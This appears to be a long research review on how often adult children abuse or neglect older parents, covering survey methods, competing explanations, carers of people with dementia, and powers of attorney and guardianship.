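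Surveys miss some older people because someone else controls their telephone or front door. In a New York survey, 1,368 eligible people refused to take part. Some of these refusals may have come from a relative, such as a son who told the interviewer that his mother wasn't interested. A relative could also have ended the call before the interviewer learned that an older person lived there. Interviewing a relative or friend in the older person's place has a similar weakness, because the relative or friend may be the abuser.

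The mode of interview also matters. On the telephone, a mother can answer "yes" or "no" without her son in the next room hearing the question, but the interviewer cannot tell whether he is listening on another handset. An interviewer who visits can ask to speak to her alone. *Elder Mistreatment and its Subtypes across Different Sociodemographic and Socioeconomic Groups* (Chen and Dong, 2015) describes a study of 3,159 older Chinese people in Chicago, whose interviewers spoke to them at home, in a private area and in their own dialect. Nearly 92 percent of the people approached took part. But a visiting interviewer has to be let in, and a parent who is ashamed may find it easier to talk by telephone than face to face.

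### One incident or ten

Most surveys count a single blow as physical abuse, though they differ on how many insults count as emotional abuse. The New York team counted a single threat to hit or throw something, but counted insults and swearing only if they happened more than ten times in the year and the person called them very serious. By these rules, 57 people had suffered threats and only 17 had suffered insults. Insults are surely much more common than threats of violence, so the ten-incident rule must have excluded most of the people who were insulted.

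The ten-incident rule greatly reduces the reported rate of insults and threats. Researchers did not apply it when they asked about the whole period since people turned 60, and 8.5 percent reported insults or threats. Under the past-year rules, only 1.6 percent did. Part of that difference comes from the shorter period, but the published figures do not show how much.

Chen and Dong avoided this problem by applying several definitions to the same answers. Their loosest definition of psychological mistreatment counted anyone who had experienced at least one of eight kinds. Requiring three kinds instead of one leaves about a quarter as many victims, judging by the correlations they published between their definitions. Their strictest definition of abuse overall counted psychological mistreatment only if it had happened at least ten times, and it ignored mild neglect and three ambiguous questions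 about money. It found roughly half as many victims as their loosest definition of abuse overall.

Surveys that set a low threshold for abuse can count too many people. The loosest definition puts a father whose daughter once insulted him during an argument in the same category as one whose daughter threatens him every day. According to *Risk factors for elder abuse severity*, researchers on the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging tried to avoid this by counting physical and financial abuse at any frequency but applying a separate rule to emotional abuse. There is still no agreed rule, and only two of the ten articles reviewed in *Elder psychological abuse* shared a definition.

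Milder mistreatment may still do harm. Using the Chicago data, *Elder Mistreatment Subtypes and Anxiety* (Zheng, Bergren and Dong, 2019) found that people who met the loosest definition of mistreatment had 1.94 times the odds of anxiety symptoms of people who did not. For the strictest definition, the figure was 1.39. This does not show that mild abuse is worse than severe abuse, because the strict definition puts people with milder mistreatment in the comparison group, which makes that group more anxious and narrows the gap. Anxious people may also remember more slights. Still, the result suggests that some of the people a strict definition leaves out are reporting more than trivial quarrels.

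Culture changes what people count as abuse. Older Chinese Americans tend to regard disrespect and being ignored as worse than hitting, according to the National Academies' *Elder Abuse and Its Prevention* (2014). Older people in Korean and Indian communities tend to tolerate financial abuse more, because parents there commonly hand property to their children in the hope of being cared for later.

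The choice of threshold affects estimates of physical abuse much less than estimates of emotional abuse. In the New York survey, 2.2 percent reported physical abuse in the past year, compared with 1.6 percent in Acierno's survey and 2.6 percent in the global estimate. For emotional abuse, the figures are 1.6, 4.6 and 11.6 percent, in the same order. A survey in rural Nepal found that 57.5 percent of older people had been neglected within three months, but only 2.4 percent reported physical mistreatment, according to *The time has come to eliminate the gaps in the under-recognized burden*.

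### Why parents protect their children

A father has more reason to hide a theft by his son than a theft by a stranger. He may want to keep the son out of prison, and may be ashamed of having raised him. A review of 19 studies of older victims, summarised by Wyman and colleagues, found that fear, guilt, shame, self-blame and the wish to protect the abuser stopped people from seeking help. Their fears included retaliation and the loss of their independence. A mother who can stay at home only because her daughter looks after her may have to move into a care home if she reports the daughter, and may never see her grandchildren again.

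Some parents do not think of themselves as victims. *Violence Against Parents by Adult Children* (Klun, Bučar Ručman and Frangež, 2024) reviewed 39 studies, several of them based on long interviews with Israeli parents. Some of these parents saw the violent child as the one who was suffering, some blamed themselves, and others treated the behaviour as a symptom of illness. A mother who thinks this way may truthfully answer "no" if an interviewer asks whether anyone abuses her. Many surveys therefore ask about specific acts, such as pushing or slapping, and let the researchers decide what counts as abuse. These surveys still miss abuse when a parent decides to lie about it.

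In a trial of the New York questionnaire, nine of the ten known victims disclosed abuse, and the tenth had some cognitive impairment. But all ten were already clients of a city agency, so the trial shows little about parents who have never told anyone.

Comparing the abusers in the survey with those in agency files gives a better clue to whether parents hide abuse by their children. Victims named 428 abusers to interviewers, including 87 spouses and 84 adult children. In the files, 39.7 percent of abusers were adult children and 26 percent were spouses. Agencies hear about many cases from the police, relatives and hospitals, and victims made fewer than a fifth of the referrals. The survey and the files would differ in this way if parents hid abuse by their children from interviewers more often than husbands and wives hid abuse by each other. For that to explain the whole difference, the survey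 would have to understate abuse by children, relative to abuse by spouses, by a factor of about 1.6. But some of the difference may come from how cases come to light, as with the Florence hospital records.

### Correcting the estimates

The New York survey recorded adult children separately from grandchildren, so it provides a check on the earlier yearly estimates. Children were 13 of the 98 physical abusers, which implies that about 0.3 percent of older people were physically abused by a child in a year. That is close to the Australian estimate of 0.26 percent. The earlier estimates were about 2 percent for neglect and 0.9 percent for emotional abuse.

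In the Spanish study, carers admitted to about three times as much mistreatment as dependent people reported. If surveys miss abuse on roughly that scale, they uncover only a third of it, and the true figure is about three times what they report. Adding a quarter for people with dementia brings the multiplier to nearly four.

If half of the physical abuse in New York happened more than a year before the interview, the rate falls to 0.15 percent. For neglect and emotional abuse, the lower estimates come from the New York survey's stricter definitions. Children made up 30 percent of those who neglected someone and 19 percent of emotional abusers, which gives rates of 0.5 percent for neglect and 0.3 percent for emotional abuse.

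| Older people harmed by a child in a year | Corrected down | Starting estimate | Corrected up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 0.15% (1 in 670) | 0.3% | 1.2% (1 in 85) |
| Neglect | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 2% | 8% (1 in 12) |
| Emotional abuse | 0.3% (1 in 330) | 0.9% | 3.6% (1 in 28) |

These corrections are guesses, but the conclusion about physical abuse doesn't depend much on them. Surveys would have to miss 97 percent of cases for children to be hitting one older person in ten. Physical abuse by children is therefore rare among older people as a whole, though it may not be rare among parents who have dementia or live with a violent son.

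The evidence does not show that neglect is rare. If only people who need help were neglected, and they made up 37.8 percent of the population as they did in Acierno's sample, their yearly risk would be between about 1 in 75 and 1 in 5. A risk of 1 in 75 would still make neglect uncommon, but that figure comes from a survey that reached very few dependent people, so the true risk is probably well above it.

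How common emotional abuse is depends mainly on how it is defined. Persistent insults or threats from a child probably affect at most a few percent of older people. Under a looser definition, like those behind the global figure of 11.6 percent, the upward correction would give about 9 percent. If a single harsh remark were enough, most parents would probably count as abused at some point.

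## Why some children abuse: the carer's stress or the abuser's dependence

Researchers have two main explanations for why a minority of children mistreat their parents. In the caregiver stress account, abuse comes from carers overwhelmed by the parent's needs. In the abuser dependency account, it comes mostly from children who depend on the parent for money or housing and who often have a mental illness or addiction.

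Suppose a widow of 82 has two children. Her daughter washes and dresses her every morning before work. Her son, who is 47, lost his job years ago, drinks heavily and lives rent-free in her spare room. Someone who believes the stress account would worry that the daughter might abuse her mother, while someone who believes the dependency account would worry about the son.

| | Caregiver stress | Abuser dependency |
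|---|---|---|
| Parents most at risk | Those who need the most help | Those who support a troubled child, even if they are healthy |
| Child most likely to abuse | The one who gives the most care | The one who relies on the parent's money or home |
| If the widow's health gets worse | The risk from her daughter rises | The risk from her son stays about the same |
| If her son finds a job and a flat | The risk from her daughter stays about the same | The risk from her son falls |

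Both accounts predict more abuse in shared homes, because a carer may move in with a frail parent and a son without an income may never move out. Evidence that abusers often live with their victims therefore cannot show which account is right.

### The origins of the stress account

Georgia Anetzberger writes in a handbook chapter that caregiving was once considered the primary cause of elder abuse. Steinmetz (1983), in *Dependency, Stress, and Violence Between Middle-Aged Care Givers and Their Elderly Parents*, interviewed 77 adult children looking after 103 dependent parents. Most of the carers were women beginning to feel the effects of aging themselves. About 71 percent of the parents used psychological methods to get their way, such as withdrawing or making the child feel guilty. When there was trouble, 65 percent of the children consulted someone outside the relationship and 20 percent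 considered moving the parent elsewhere. Ten percent used violence, as a last resort. Parents were violent towards their carers more often, in 18 percent of cases.

The interviews show how wearing this care can be, but everyone in the sample was looking after a dependent parent. Without a comparison group whose parents needed no care, Steinmetz could not tell whether dependence made abuse more likely. Nine in ten of the children in the sample cared for their parent without resorting to violence.

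The stress account also drew partly on an analogy with child abuse, in which a parent worn out by a small child's demands lashes out. Finkelhor and Pillemer (1985), in *Elder Abuse*, thought the analogy misleading. Parents are legally responsible for their young children and nearly always live with them, whereas most adult children are not legally responsible for their parents, and fewer than one in ten older Americans lived with a child. Also, in many cases the abuser depended on the victim. They describe a man of 66 with multiple sclerosis whose middle-aged son had left the military because of emotional problems and had not worked for years. The son visited to ask for food and money, and attacked his father when refused. Finkelhor and Pillemer suggested that such violence may be "a rebellion against the position of dependency".

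### Comparing victims with other older people

Many older people have a chronic illness, so finding that abuse victims need help means little without a comparison with others their age. *Dangers of Dependency* (Pillemer, 1985) compared physically abused older people with others who had not been abused. The victims were no more dependent than the others, but they were more likely to be supporting a dependent relative, who was also the abuser.

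A larger test used the random survey of people aged 65 and over in Boston. *Causes of elder abuse* (Pillemer and Finkelhor, 1989) reports the results, and an earlier manuscript, *Correlates of Elder Abuse* (Finkelhor and Pillemer, 1987), gives them in detail. The survey counted any violence since the person turned 65, serious or repeated neglect, and insults or threats that had happened at least ten times in a year. The researchers later reinterviewed 46 victims, who described their abuser, and 216 other people, who described a close relative.

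| What the older people reported | Victims and their abusers | Others and a close relative |
|---|---|---|
| Relative had at some time been under arrest | 20% | 3% |
| Relative had been in a psychiatric hospital | 20% | 3% |
| Relative relied on the older person for household repairs | 60% | 29% |
| Relative relied on the older person for transport | 36% | 11% |
| Older person needed help with shopping | 23% | 25% |
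| Older person relied on the relative for cooking and cleaning | 42% | 47% |

Finkelhor and Pillemer concluded that victims were in no respect more dependent on their abusers than other older people were on their relatives, but 33 percent of victims relied on the abuser for transport, compared with 16 percent in the other group. The abusers had also had more trouble in their own lives. In the year before the abuse, 40 percent had lost a relative, compared with 18 percent of the others. Stress may well have contributed to the abuse, but much of that stress came from something other than looking after the victim.

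Some of the differences in the table arise because 63 percent of the abusers were husbands or wives, compared with 27 percent of the relatives who were not abusive. A husband of 75 is more likely than a son of 45 to be in poor health or to rely on the older person at home. The researchers therefore also separately analysed the relatives who were not spouses, almost all of them sons and daughters. They considered all the characteristics together and calculated how much weight each had in distinguishing abusers from non-abusers. The abuser's dependence on the older person had the most weight (0.66), followed by signs of personal trouble such as arrests, drinking and psychiatric problems (0.57), and recent upheavals in the abuser's life (0.42). The older person's disability (0.27) and dependence on the relative (0.19) had less weight.

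This is the best early evidence on children specifically, and it favours the dependency account. But if 63 percent of the 46 abusers were spouses, at most about 17 were children. Everything the researchers knew about the abusers came from their victims, who had reason to describe them harshly. Hardly anyone in either group needed help with dressing, walking or getting out of bed, so the survey could not test the stress account on the families it fits best.

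### Evidence from carers

Studies of carers usually link burden to at least some kinds of abuse. *Contextual Factors Associated with Abuse of Home-Dwelling Persons with Dementia* found that carers who felt more burdened were more likely to abuse the person psychologically. It also cites a Hong Kong study by Yan and Kwok, in which carers' stress predicted verbal abuse but not physical abuse.

Abuse may be more closely related to how burdened the carer feels than to how much care the parent needs. Klun and colleagues' review of violence against parents describes a study of 104 adult children in which violence was apparently linked more to the stress carers perceived than to the amount of care they gave. *Elder psychological abuse* summarises work by Liu and colleagues, who found that emotional abuse was more common when carers felt burdened or isolated. It was less common when the older person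 had more difficulty with activities of daily living, which is the opposite of what the stress account predicts.

A carer may also feel burdened because of her own troubles. A daughter with depression may find an hour of care unbearable when her sister would only find it dull. If her depression also makes her shout, burden and shouting will go together even though caring did not cause the shouting. Testing whether burden causes abuse requires changing the burden and seeing whether the abuse changes. Hsieh and colleagues, in the same review, found that carers became less psychologically abusive when their burden fell. However, they also measured stress at work, which suggests that these were paid carers.

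Some of the link between burden and abuse comes from how questionnaires measure the risk of abuse. *Family caregiver mistreatment of the elderly*, a study of dependent older people and their relatives in Barcelona, used the Caregiver Abuse Screen, as did Dong and Li in Chicago. One of its questions is whether the carer often feels too exhausted to meet the parent's needs. Answering yes raises the carer's risk score, so the screen partly measures the same strain that researchers then use to explain the result.

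The Boston survey and the studies of carers cover different people, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Most people over 65 do not need nursing, so exhausted carers cannot commit most of the abuse that a general survey finds. Exhaustion may still raise the risk of abuse in families that provide nursing.

Brandl and Raymond argue in *Policy Implications of Recognizing that Caregiver Stress is Not the Primary Cause* (2013) that treating carers' stress as the main cause of abuse harms efforts to end it. If a social worker thinks that a man hit his mother because he was worn out, she may arrange a break for him instead of protection for his mother. Explaining the abuse by his stress can also make his mother seem responsible, because her needs become the reason he hit her. According to *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing?*, concern about blaming victims led researchers to look more closely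 at carers and other potential abusers.

Explaining abuse by the carer's stress risks excusing abusers, but that does not make the explanation false, and a tired carer is still responsible for hitting someone. The objection is more serious where the evidence for stress is weak, as it is for violence, because an abuser has an obvious interest in telling a doctor that he is exhausted.

### Mental illness, addiction and a shared home

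In a review of 39 studies, Klun and colleagues report that between 5.9 and 40 percent of parents suffer violence from their adult children. This range is a poor guide to how common the violence is, because the two figures measure different things. The 5.9 percent is for physical abuse in a random sample of 203 Americans aged 65 and over. The 40 percent is for 687 Swedish parents who were not chosen at random, and it counts property crime by their children at any time in the parents' lives. The figure for 2014 alone was 10 percent. Only about two of the 39 studies used representative samples.

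The highest rates of recent violence in the review come from Japan. Among 379 parents of adult children with schizophrenia, 34.8 percent said that the child had been physically violent towards them in the past year, and 25.3 percent reported psychological violence. This sample was not random either. If one older person in a hundred had a child with schizophrenia, and those parents suffered physical violence at the same rate, the victims would make up about 0.35 percent of all older people each year. That is more than the 0.3 percent whom the New York survey suggests are physically abused by any of their children. Either the Japanese families experienced more violence than most families of people with schizophrenia, or surveys miss a great deal of this violence. Even in this sample, most of the children had not been physically violent towards their parents in the past year.

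Drug and alcohol problems appear in many of the studies. Parents whose children had drug problems reported more violence and damage to property in the past year. In an American study of 62 adult children, those who abused a parent were often unmarried and more likely to be alcoholics than those who did not. A Korean study, *Exploring Factors Associated with Perceived Changes in Severity of Elder Abuse*, found that older people whose abusers had behavioural problems were more likely to say that the abuse had got worse. Those whose abusers felt burdened by care were less likely to say that it had eased. Both explanations, the carer's stress and the abuser's dependence, may therefore apply to the same group of abusers.

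Living together is one of the most consistent risk factors for abuse. *Risk factors for elder abuse severity*, which used data from the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, found that people who lived with their abuser had twice the odds of highly severe abuse, and nearly three times the odds when the abuse was physical. A decline in the person's ability to manage everyday tasks had no clear link with severity. These figures cover all abusers, including spouses.

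The abuser's financial dependence is a less certain risk factor than the Boston results suggest. *Impact of Sensitization of Family Caregivers upon Treatment Compliance among Geriatric Patients* cites a meta-analysis by Johansson that found no extra risk from a carer's financial dependence. Recent reviews tend to list both sets of risk factors without choosing between them. *Unmasking Elder Abuse* lists carers' burnout, a shared household and the abuser's economic dependence. *The Depths of Elder Abuse* emphasises the victim's need for help with eating, medicines and washing, but warns that such factors do not necessarily cause abuse on their own.

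### Neglect, theft and violence

Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating all abuse as one thing. The Boston researchers combined violence, insults and neglect because they had too few cases to separate them, and they left out theft.

Neglect fits the stress account best, since only parents who need help can be neglected. This may help to explain why two surveys had different results on whether dependence raises the risk of abuse. *Prevalence, pattern and predictors of elder abuse in rural communities* found a greater risk among people who depended on others for daily activities in rural Nigeria, where neglect was the most common form of abuse and children were the main perpetrators. *Prevalence patterns and associated factors of elder abuse in an urban slum* found no such link in eastern India. But a carer may neglect a parent because they are exhausted or drunk, and surveys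 rarely record the reason.

Insults and shouting seem to come from both the carer's stress and the abuser's dependence. They were linked to the older person's need for help in Acierno and colleagues' survey and to carers' stress in Hong Kong. In one study in Klun and colleagues' review, married children who committed psychological violence earned less on average than those who did not, which suggests money trouble. Married daughters were also more than twice as likely as married sons to commit it, and the explanation offered was that daughters do more to support their parents.

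The evidence on physical abuse points more towards the abuser's own problems. Acierno and colleagues, and Yan and Kwok, found the link with emotional or verbal abuse but not with physical abuse. The schizophrenia and drug studies, by contrast, report high rates of violence.

Adult children can steal from a parent without being worn out by caring for them. Klun and colleagues note that few people can pay for heavy drug use from a legal income, and in one Swedish survey more than half the parents said that their children had stolen from them. Living with the parent also makes theft easier, because the child can reach a purse, a bank card and the post more readily than one in another town. In the Canadian study, people who lived with their abuser had 49 times the odds of severe financial abuse, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 12 to 157.

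### When the abuser is the needier one

A son who lives in his mother's house and spends her pension is physically stronger than she is, but she owns the home, controls the money while she can still manage it, and could ask him to leave. *Abuse in Colombian elderly and its association with socioeconomic conditions and functionality* describes the idea that some adult sons become aggressive to make up for a "perceived power deficit". On this view, he hits her partly because he resents needing her.

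An abusive son's strength still matters, because it determines whether a parent can stop him. Finkelhor and Pillemer's 1985 paper describes a couple who had always cared for their brain-damaged son, then aged 35. He sometimes lashed out, but his father had been able to hold him back. As the father grew older and weaker, he could no longer do this, and the son, who was as dependent as before, severely beat both parents.

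Parents often don't use the power they have, partly because they want to protect the child, which also keeps many from reporting abuse. In one study that Klun and colleagues reviewed, Norwegian police officers said parents generally did not want restraining orders, because they wanted to stay in touch and know the child was safe. Many of the Japanese parents came to see living apart as the only solution, but it took years of violence. These parents are vulnerable because of their attachment to the child as well as their age.

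In other families the harm does come with the parent's decline. *How did I get here?*, a study of older Australian women, notes that abuse may begin or resume when a relative becomes the main carer, sometimes years after an abusive spouse or child had stopped. Klun and colleagues summarise interviews with 15 abusive children, one group of whom did not fit the dependency account. The children in this group were married, had no mental illness, wanted control and remembered their parents as overbearing.

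Some researchers suggest that this kind of resentment can lead to revenge. *A Prospective Study on Child Abuse and Elder Mistreatment* describes the idea that children who were mistreated may retaliate once their parents need help. The evidence in Klun and colleagues' review is mixed. One small American study found that violence in childhood better explained why parents abuse children than why adult children abuse parents, but a later study of Chinese Americans found that people abused as children were more likely to mistreat their parents. A son who acts from revenge may not depend on his father at all, and may have waited until his father was too weak to hit back.

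## Parents with dementia, who cannot watch or report

Dementia weakens the memory, communication and judgement that people need to recognise, prevent and report mistreatment, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Dementia and Elder Mistreatment*. A woman with dementia whose son shoves her may forget it before she can tell her doctor or daughter, and if she does complain, her family may put the complaint down to her illness.

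Dementia is therefore the closest thing to a test of how children behave when a parent can no longer check on them, but it is a poor test because the illness also makes the parent much harder to look after. If a daughter starts swearing at her mother in the third year of the illness, she may have stopped restraining herself because her mother won't remember, or she may be worn out from hearing the same question forty times a day.

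### Finding out what happens

A parent with dementia may be unable to describe abuse, so researchers usually question the carer, who was there. Cooper, Blanchard and colleagues (2010) report in *Family carers' distress and abusive behaviour* that carers' own answers revealed more abuse than assessors found by looking for signs of it. An assessor may notice a bruise but cannot see shouting that happened the week before. Carers can still hide abuse, but the questions are about specific acts, and many carers who admit to these acts do not think of them as abusive.

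Another method is to have experts judge evidence gathered about each family. In *Screening for abuse and neglect of people with dementia* (Wiglesworth, Mosqueda and colleagues, 2010), researchers visited 129 people with dementia and their carers at home and collected evidence about the past year. A panel then used criteria fixed in advance to judge whether each person had been abused or neglected. The panel could consider the circumstances, but it could only judge what the researchers had found.

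Researchers can also ask the person with dementia. A Swedish research protocol, *REAGERA-dementia*, cites a Chinese study in which older people reported more abuse than their carers did. Some of these reports may be mistaken, but the result also suggests that carers leave some abuse unreported.

### What carers admit

The best-known English survey, published in 2009 by Claudia Cooper and her colleagues at University College London, covered 220 family carers of people newly referred to psychiatric services in London and Essex. The carers rated how often they had shown each of ten behaviours in the previous three months, from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time). Five were psychological, such as shouting or threatening to send the person to a care home, and five were physical, such as slapping or withholding food. The survey counted a score of 2 ("sometimes") or higher on any behaviour as significant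 abuse.

According to Medical Xpress' *'Abusive behavior' towards people with dementia by family carers is common* (2009), 52.3 percent of the family carers reported some abusive behaviour and 33.6 percent significant abuse. Only three carers (1.4 percent) reported significant physical abuse. The trade magazine Community Care adds that 3 percent were sometimes afraid they might hit or hurt the person they cared for.

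The word "significant" is misleading here, because it would cover a carer who sometimes used a harsh tone of voice. Gill Livingston, one of the researchers, suggested that minor abuse might need a new definition.

The figure for physical abuse could be too low, because 99 of the 319 eligible carers refused to take part or could not be reached. The information sheet warned that the researchers could not keep serious harm confidential, which gave violent carers a reason to refuse. If one in five of the missing carers was physically abusive, the true rate would be about 7 percent, five times the reported rate but still a small minority.

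A year later, 131 of the carers answered again. The share reporting any abusive behaviour had risen from 48.1 to 61.8 percent, but the share reporting significant abuse had barely changed, from 31.5 to 34.4 percent. Most carers had first answered during a psychiatrist's visit and now replied by post, so some of the rise may be due to carers answering more frankly.

Wiglesworth and colleagues' panel found mistreatment in 47.3 percent of families. A blog summary, *Research on Mistreatment of People with Dementia by their Caregivers* (2010), reports psychological abuse in 42 percent, neglect in 14 percent and physical abuse in 10 percent. The families were a convenience sample, recruited because they were available, so the figures may not hold for others.

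*Abusive episodes among home-dwelling persons with dementia and their informal caregivers* (Steinsheim, Saga and colleagues, 2022) analysed 540 of the anonymous questionnaires collected from carers across Norway in 2021. *Alcohol Use and Abusive or Neglectful Behaviors Among Family Caregivers* (Hernandez Chilatra, Browning and colleagues, 2025) used short diaries that 453 Americans living with a relative with dementia or milder cognitive impairment filled in every morning for 21 days. Nearly 70 percent of these carers were looking after a parent, parent-in-law or stepparent. *Prevalence of Elder Abuse and Neglect of Persons with Dementia* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 27 studies covering 11,246 pairs of carers and people with dementia.

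| Study | Method | Any | Psychological | Physical | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiglesworth and colleagues | Expert panel, past year | 47.3% | 42% | 10% | 14% |
| Steinsheim and colleagues | Anonymous questionnaire, past year | 66.3% | 63.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Hernandez Chilatra and colleagues | Daily diary, 21 days | 75.3% | 39.3% | 9.3% | 64.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Meta-analysis | 41% | 43% | 10% | 16% |

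In the meta-analysis, the estimated rate of psychological abuse is higher than the rate of abuse of any kind. This is impossible within a single group of people, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of studies.

Physical abuse is close to 10 percent in all four rows, but the rates of neglect differ widely. In the American diary, carers recorded each morning whether they had ignored a reasonable request for help or skipped help with a meal or washing. Few people would remember such lapses a year later. *The Role of Appraisal in Caregiver Characteristics Associated with Elder Neglect* (Batista-Malat, Gassoumis and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 92 carers in California. The survey covered a whole year and more serious failures, such as not providing food, water or medical care, and 19.6 percent of the carers reported neglect.

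### Children and spouses

The Norwegian survey reported results for children and spouses separately.

| Admitted at least one incident in the past year | Children | Spouses and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Any abuse | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| Psychological abuse | 45.6% | 74.8% |
| Physical abuse | 0.6% (1 of 171) | 14.9% (48 of 322) |

The English figures also suggest that few children are violent towards parents with dementia. Of the 220 carers, 120 were looking after a parent. Even if all three carers who reported physical abuse were sons or daughters, the rate among children would be 2.5 percent.

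As in general surveys, living arrangements may explain much of the gap between children and spouses. *Contextual Factors Associated with Abuse of Home-Dwelling Persons with Dementia* analyzed the Norwegian data and found that being a spouse was the most prominent risk factor for both psychological and physical abuse, but it suggests that living together might be the real reason.

The American diaries support this suspicion, because everyone who kept one lived with the person they cared for. In three weeks, 42 of the 453 carers reported physical aggression. If those caring for parents, parents-in-law and stepparents had been violent at the Norwegian children's rate, they would have accounted for only two of the 42. The remaining 136 carers would then have accounted for the other 40, a rate of 29 percent, about twice what Norwegian spouses reported for a whole year. It is much more likely that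 children who live with a parent with dementia are violent more often than children who visit. Both surveys asked about pushing, grabbing and pinching, so a difference in wording is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the American carers volunteered in response to advertisements and outreach, and may have been under more strain than most.

Sun and colleagues also found higher rates of abuse in studies where the carers' average age was under 60. Carers under 60 are more likely to be the person's children than their spouse, so spouses may not be the more abusive group everywhere.

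### Why the rates are so high

General surveys find much less abuse than these studies, partly because they ask different people and count differently. *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect*, a population survey, found that 4.6 percent of older people had suffered abuse or neglect in the past year, based on how often mistreatment happened and how serious the older person thought it was. The Norwegian figure of 66.3 percent includes cases with only a single incident of any kind. The most common form was shouting or yelling. In the past year, 55 percent of the carers had done it at least once, but only 11 percent had done it more than ten times.

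Much of the gap between abuse rates in dementia studies and in general surveys may come from asking carers. Yan (2019), in *Elder Abuse by Family Caregiver*, put the same questions to 592 carers of people with dementia and 101 carers of older people without it. Overall, 52.7 percent reported psychological aggression and 11 percent physical assault, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The second group was small, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. But if dementia increased abuse as much as the gap suggests, the difference would have been obvious.

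Carers of people with dementia also face more aggression. In the English survey, 13 carers said that the person they cared for was physically abusive to them at least sometimes, and three said this of their own behaviour. People with dementia often do not understand that they are hurting someone. In Norway, 27.5 percent of carers who had experienced physical aggression had been physically abusive themselves, compared with 8.1 percent of the others. Wiglesworth and colleagues found that the person's aggression was the best way to identify mistreatment. By their figures, a screen based on it would have picked out 46 of the 61 mistreated people but also 20 of the 68 others. Aggression and mistreatment may each lead to the other, since a confused man may hit out because his son has grabbed him.

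Long hours together give more opportunity for quarrels. More than half of the English carers who answered twice were recorded as caring for 168 hours a week, meaning they lived with the person and felt unable to leave. *The determinants of family carers' abusive behaviour to people with dementia* (2010), based on the same survey, found more abuse among carers who spent more hours caring, felt more burdened or suffered more abuse themselves. But *Risk and Protective Factors for Abuse and Neglect in Daily Caregiving* (Yefimova, Pickering and colleagues, 2019), a diary study of 50 carers, found that spending the whole day together did not raise the risk, whereas a disrupted routine did.

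### Lost oversight or greater strain

The remaining explanation is that carers behave worse because they are less likely to be found out. This is difficult to test, because most things that increase oversight also reduce strain. A home-care worker who comes every morning does some of the washing and dressing, and she is also a witness. In the English follow-up, abuse increased more among families who had received fewer hours of home care at the start. That could be because the carers had less help, because fewer people were watching them, or because people with the most difficult behaviour are more likely to refuse home care. The Norwegian finding that physical abuse was less common among carers with a named contact in the local health service is just as ambiguous.

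Other results fit the oversight explanation less well. The person's score on a test of memory and thinking did not predict whether abuse would increase over the following year, although a parent with a worse memory is less able to notice and report abuse. This counts against the strain explanation too, because people with more severe dementia usually need more care. In Norway, psychological abuse was more common when a family doctor was following up the person with dementia, but doctors may see the most difficult cases more often.

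Diary studies come closest to separating the effect of a parent's inability to remember and report from the effect of the carer's circumstances, because that inability changes little from one day to the next. Hernandez Chilatra and colleagues found that on days when carers drank alcohol, the odds of physical aggression were 2.3 times as high and the odds of neglect 1.7 times as high, even after allowing for whether the carer was generally a heavy drinker. Drinking may explain why a son is rougher on some days than on others, but he might still hold back on all of them if he thought that his mother would tell someone.

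The kinds of abuse that carers admit to also point towards strain. Shouting is by far the most common, and people usually shout on impulse. If carers were deliberately taking advantage of a parent who couldn't remember, there should be more abuse that benefits them, such as theft, yet only 3.9 percent of Norwegian carers admitted any financial abuse. However, a carer who steals because nobody will notice is unlikely to confess, even on an anonymous questionnaire.

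No existing study can separate the effect of lost oversight from the effect of strain. That would take an experiment in which some families got help with the work from someone who never saw how the carer treated the parent, and others got regular visits from someone who talked to the parent alone but did none of the work. Even professional visitors might miss a lot of abuse. In *Health and social care staff's recognition of elder abuse* (Johansson, Sandberg and colleagues, 2024), 39 Swedish dementia care staff responded to scenarios and were inconsistent about what counted as abuse.

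The evidence suggests that most children who could harm a parent unseen do not do so seriously. Half of the Norwegian sons and daughters reported no abusive incident in a year, and all but one reported no violence. Affection or conscience seems to restrain them even when nobody is watching. But abuse is more common where oversight is weakest, particularly among people who live with a parent with dementia, and the surveys probably miss the worst cases. The lack of oversight matters more to a parent whose son already has a temper or a drinking problem, because her complaints may once have held him back.

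## Control of a parent's money through powers of attorney and guardianship

Theft leaves more of a record than most other kinds of abuse. If a son shoves his mother when they are alone, the only trace may be a bruise, but if he pays his rent from her account, the payment stays on her bank statements. Once a parent has dementia, whether anyone reads those statements depends largely on the legal arrangement that gave the child access to the money.

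### How a power of attorney works

A parent makes a power of attorney privately, while she still has capacity. In England and Wales the usual kind is the lasting power of attorney, which has one version for money and property and another for health and care. The parent signs in front of a witness. Someone outside the family, such as her doctor or an old friend, then certifies that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her. Each agent (a person who will act for her) signs to accept the duties, but has no authority until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, registers the form. Registration took an average of 45 working days in the year to March 2026, according to the *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (Office of the Public Guardian, 2026).

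The parent chooses whether a financial power of attorney takes effect on registration or only when she loses mental capacity. The first option lets a daughter do the banking while her mother recovers from a broken hip, for example. A health power of attorney applies only to decisions the parent cannot make herself.

American law on powers of attorney varies by state. The parent usually signs the document before a notary, who checks her identity, and then gives it to the agent. A power of attorney is durable if it stays in force after she loses capacity. Many take effect at once, but a parent can write one that starts only when a doctor certifies that she can no longer manage. Most states do not register these documents, so nobody knows how many exist.

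In both countries, a financial agent can usually run the parent's accounts, collect her pension, and sell her investments and house, but cannot make a new will for her. The agent must act in her interest and keep her money separate from their own. English agents may give presents of a reasonable size from her money, but only on occasions such as birthdays and weddings. In many American states, agents can make gifts only if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

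Nobody routinely checks what the agent does. The Public Guardian normally investigates only if someone raises a concern and the parent has lost capacity. In the United States a relative can ask a court to make the agent produce accounts, but the relative has to suspect something first.

### How guardianship works

A court imposes guardianship after a parent loses capacity, and it is often needed because she never signed a power of attorney. Someone, often a child, petitions the court with medical evidence. The court notifies the parent and her close relatives and holds a hearing. A judge who finds that she cannot manage her affairs transfers some or all of her decisions to a guardian. In many states a guardian makes personal and health decisions and a conservator makes financial ones, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*.

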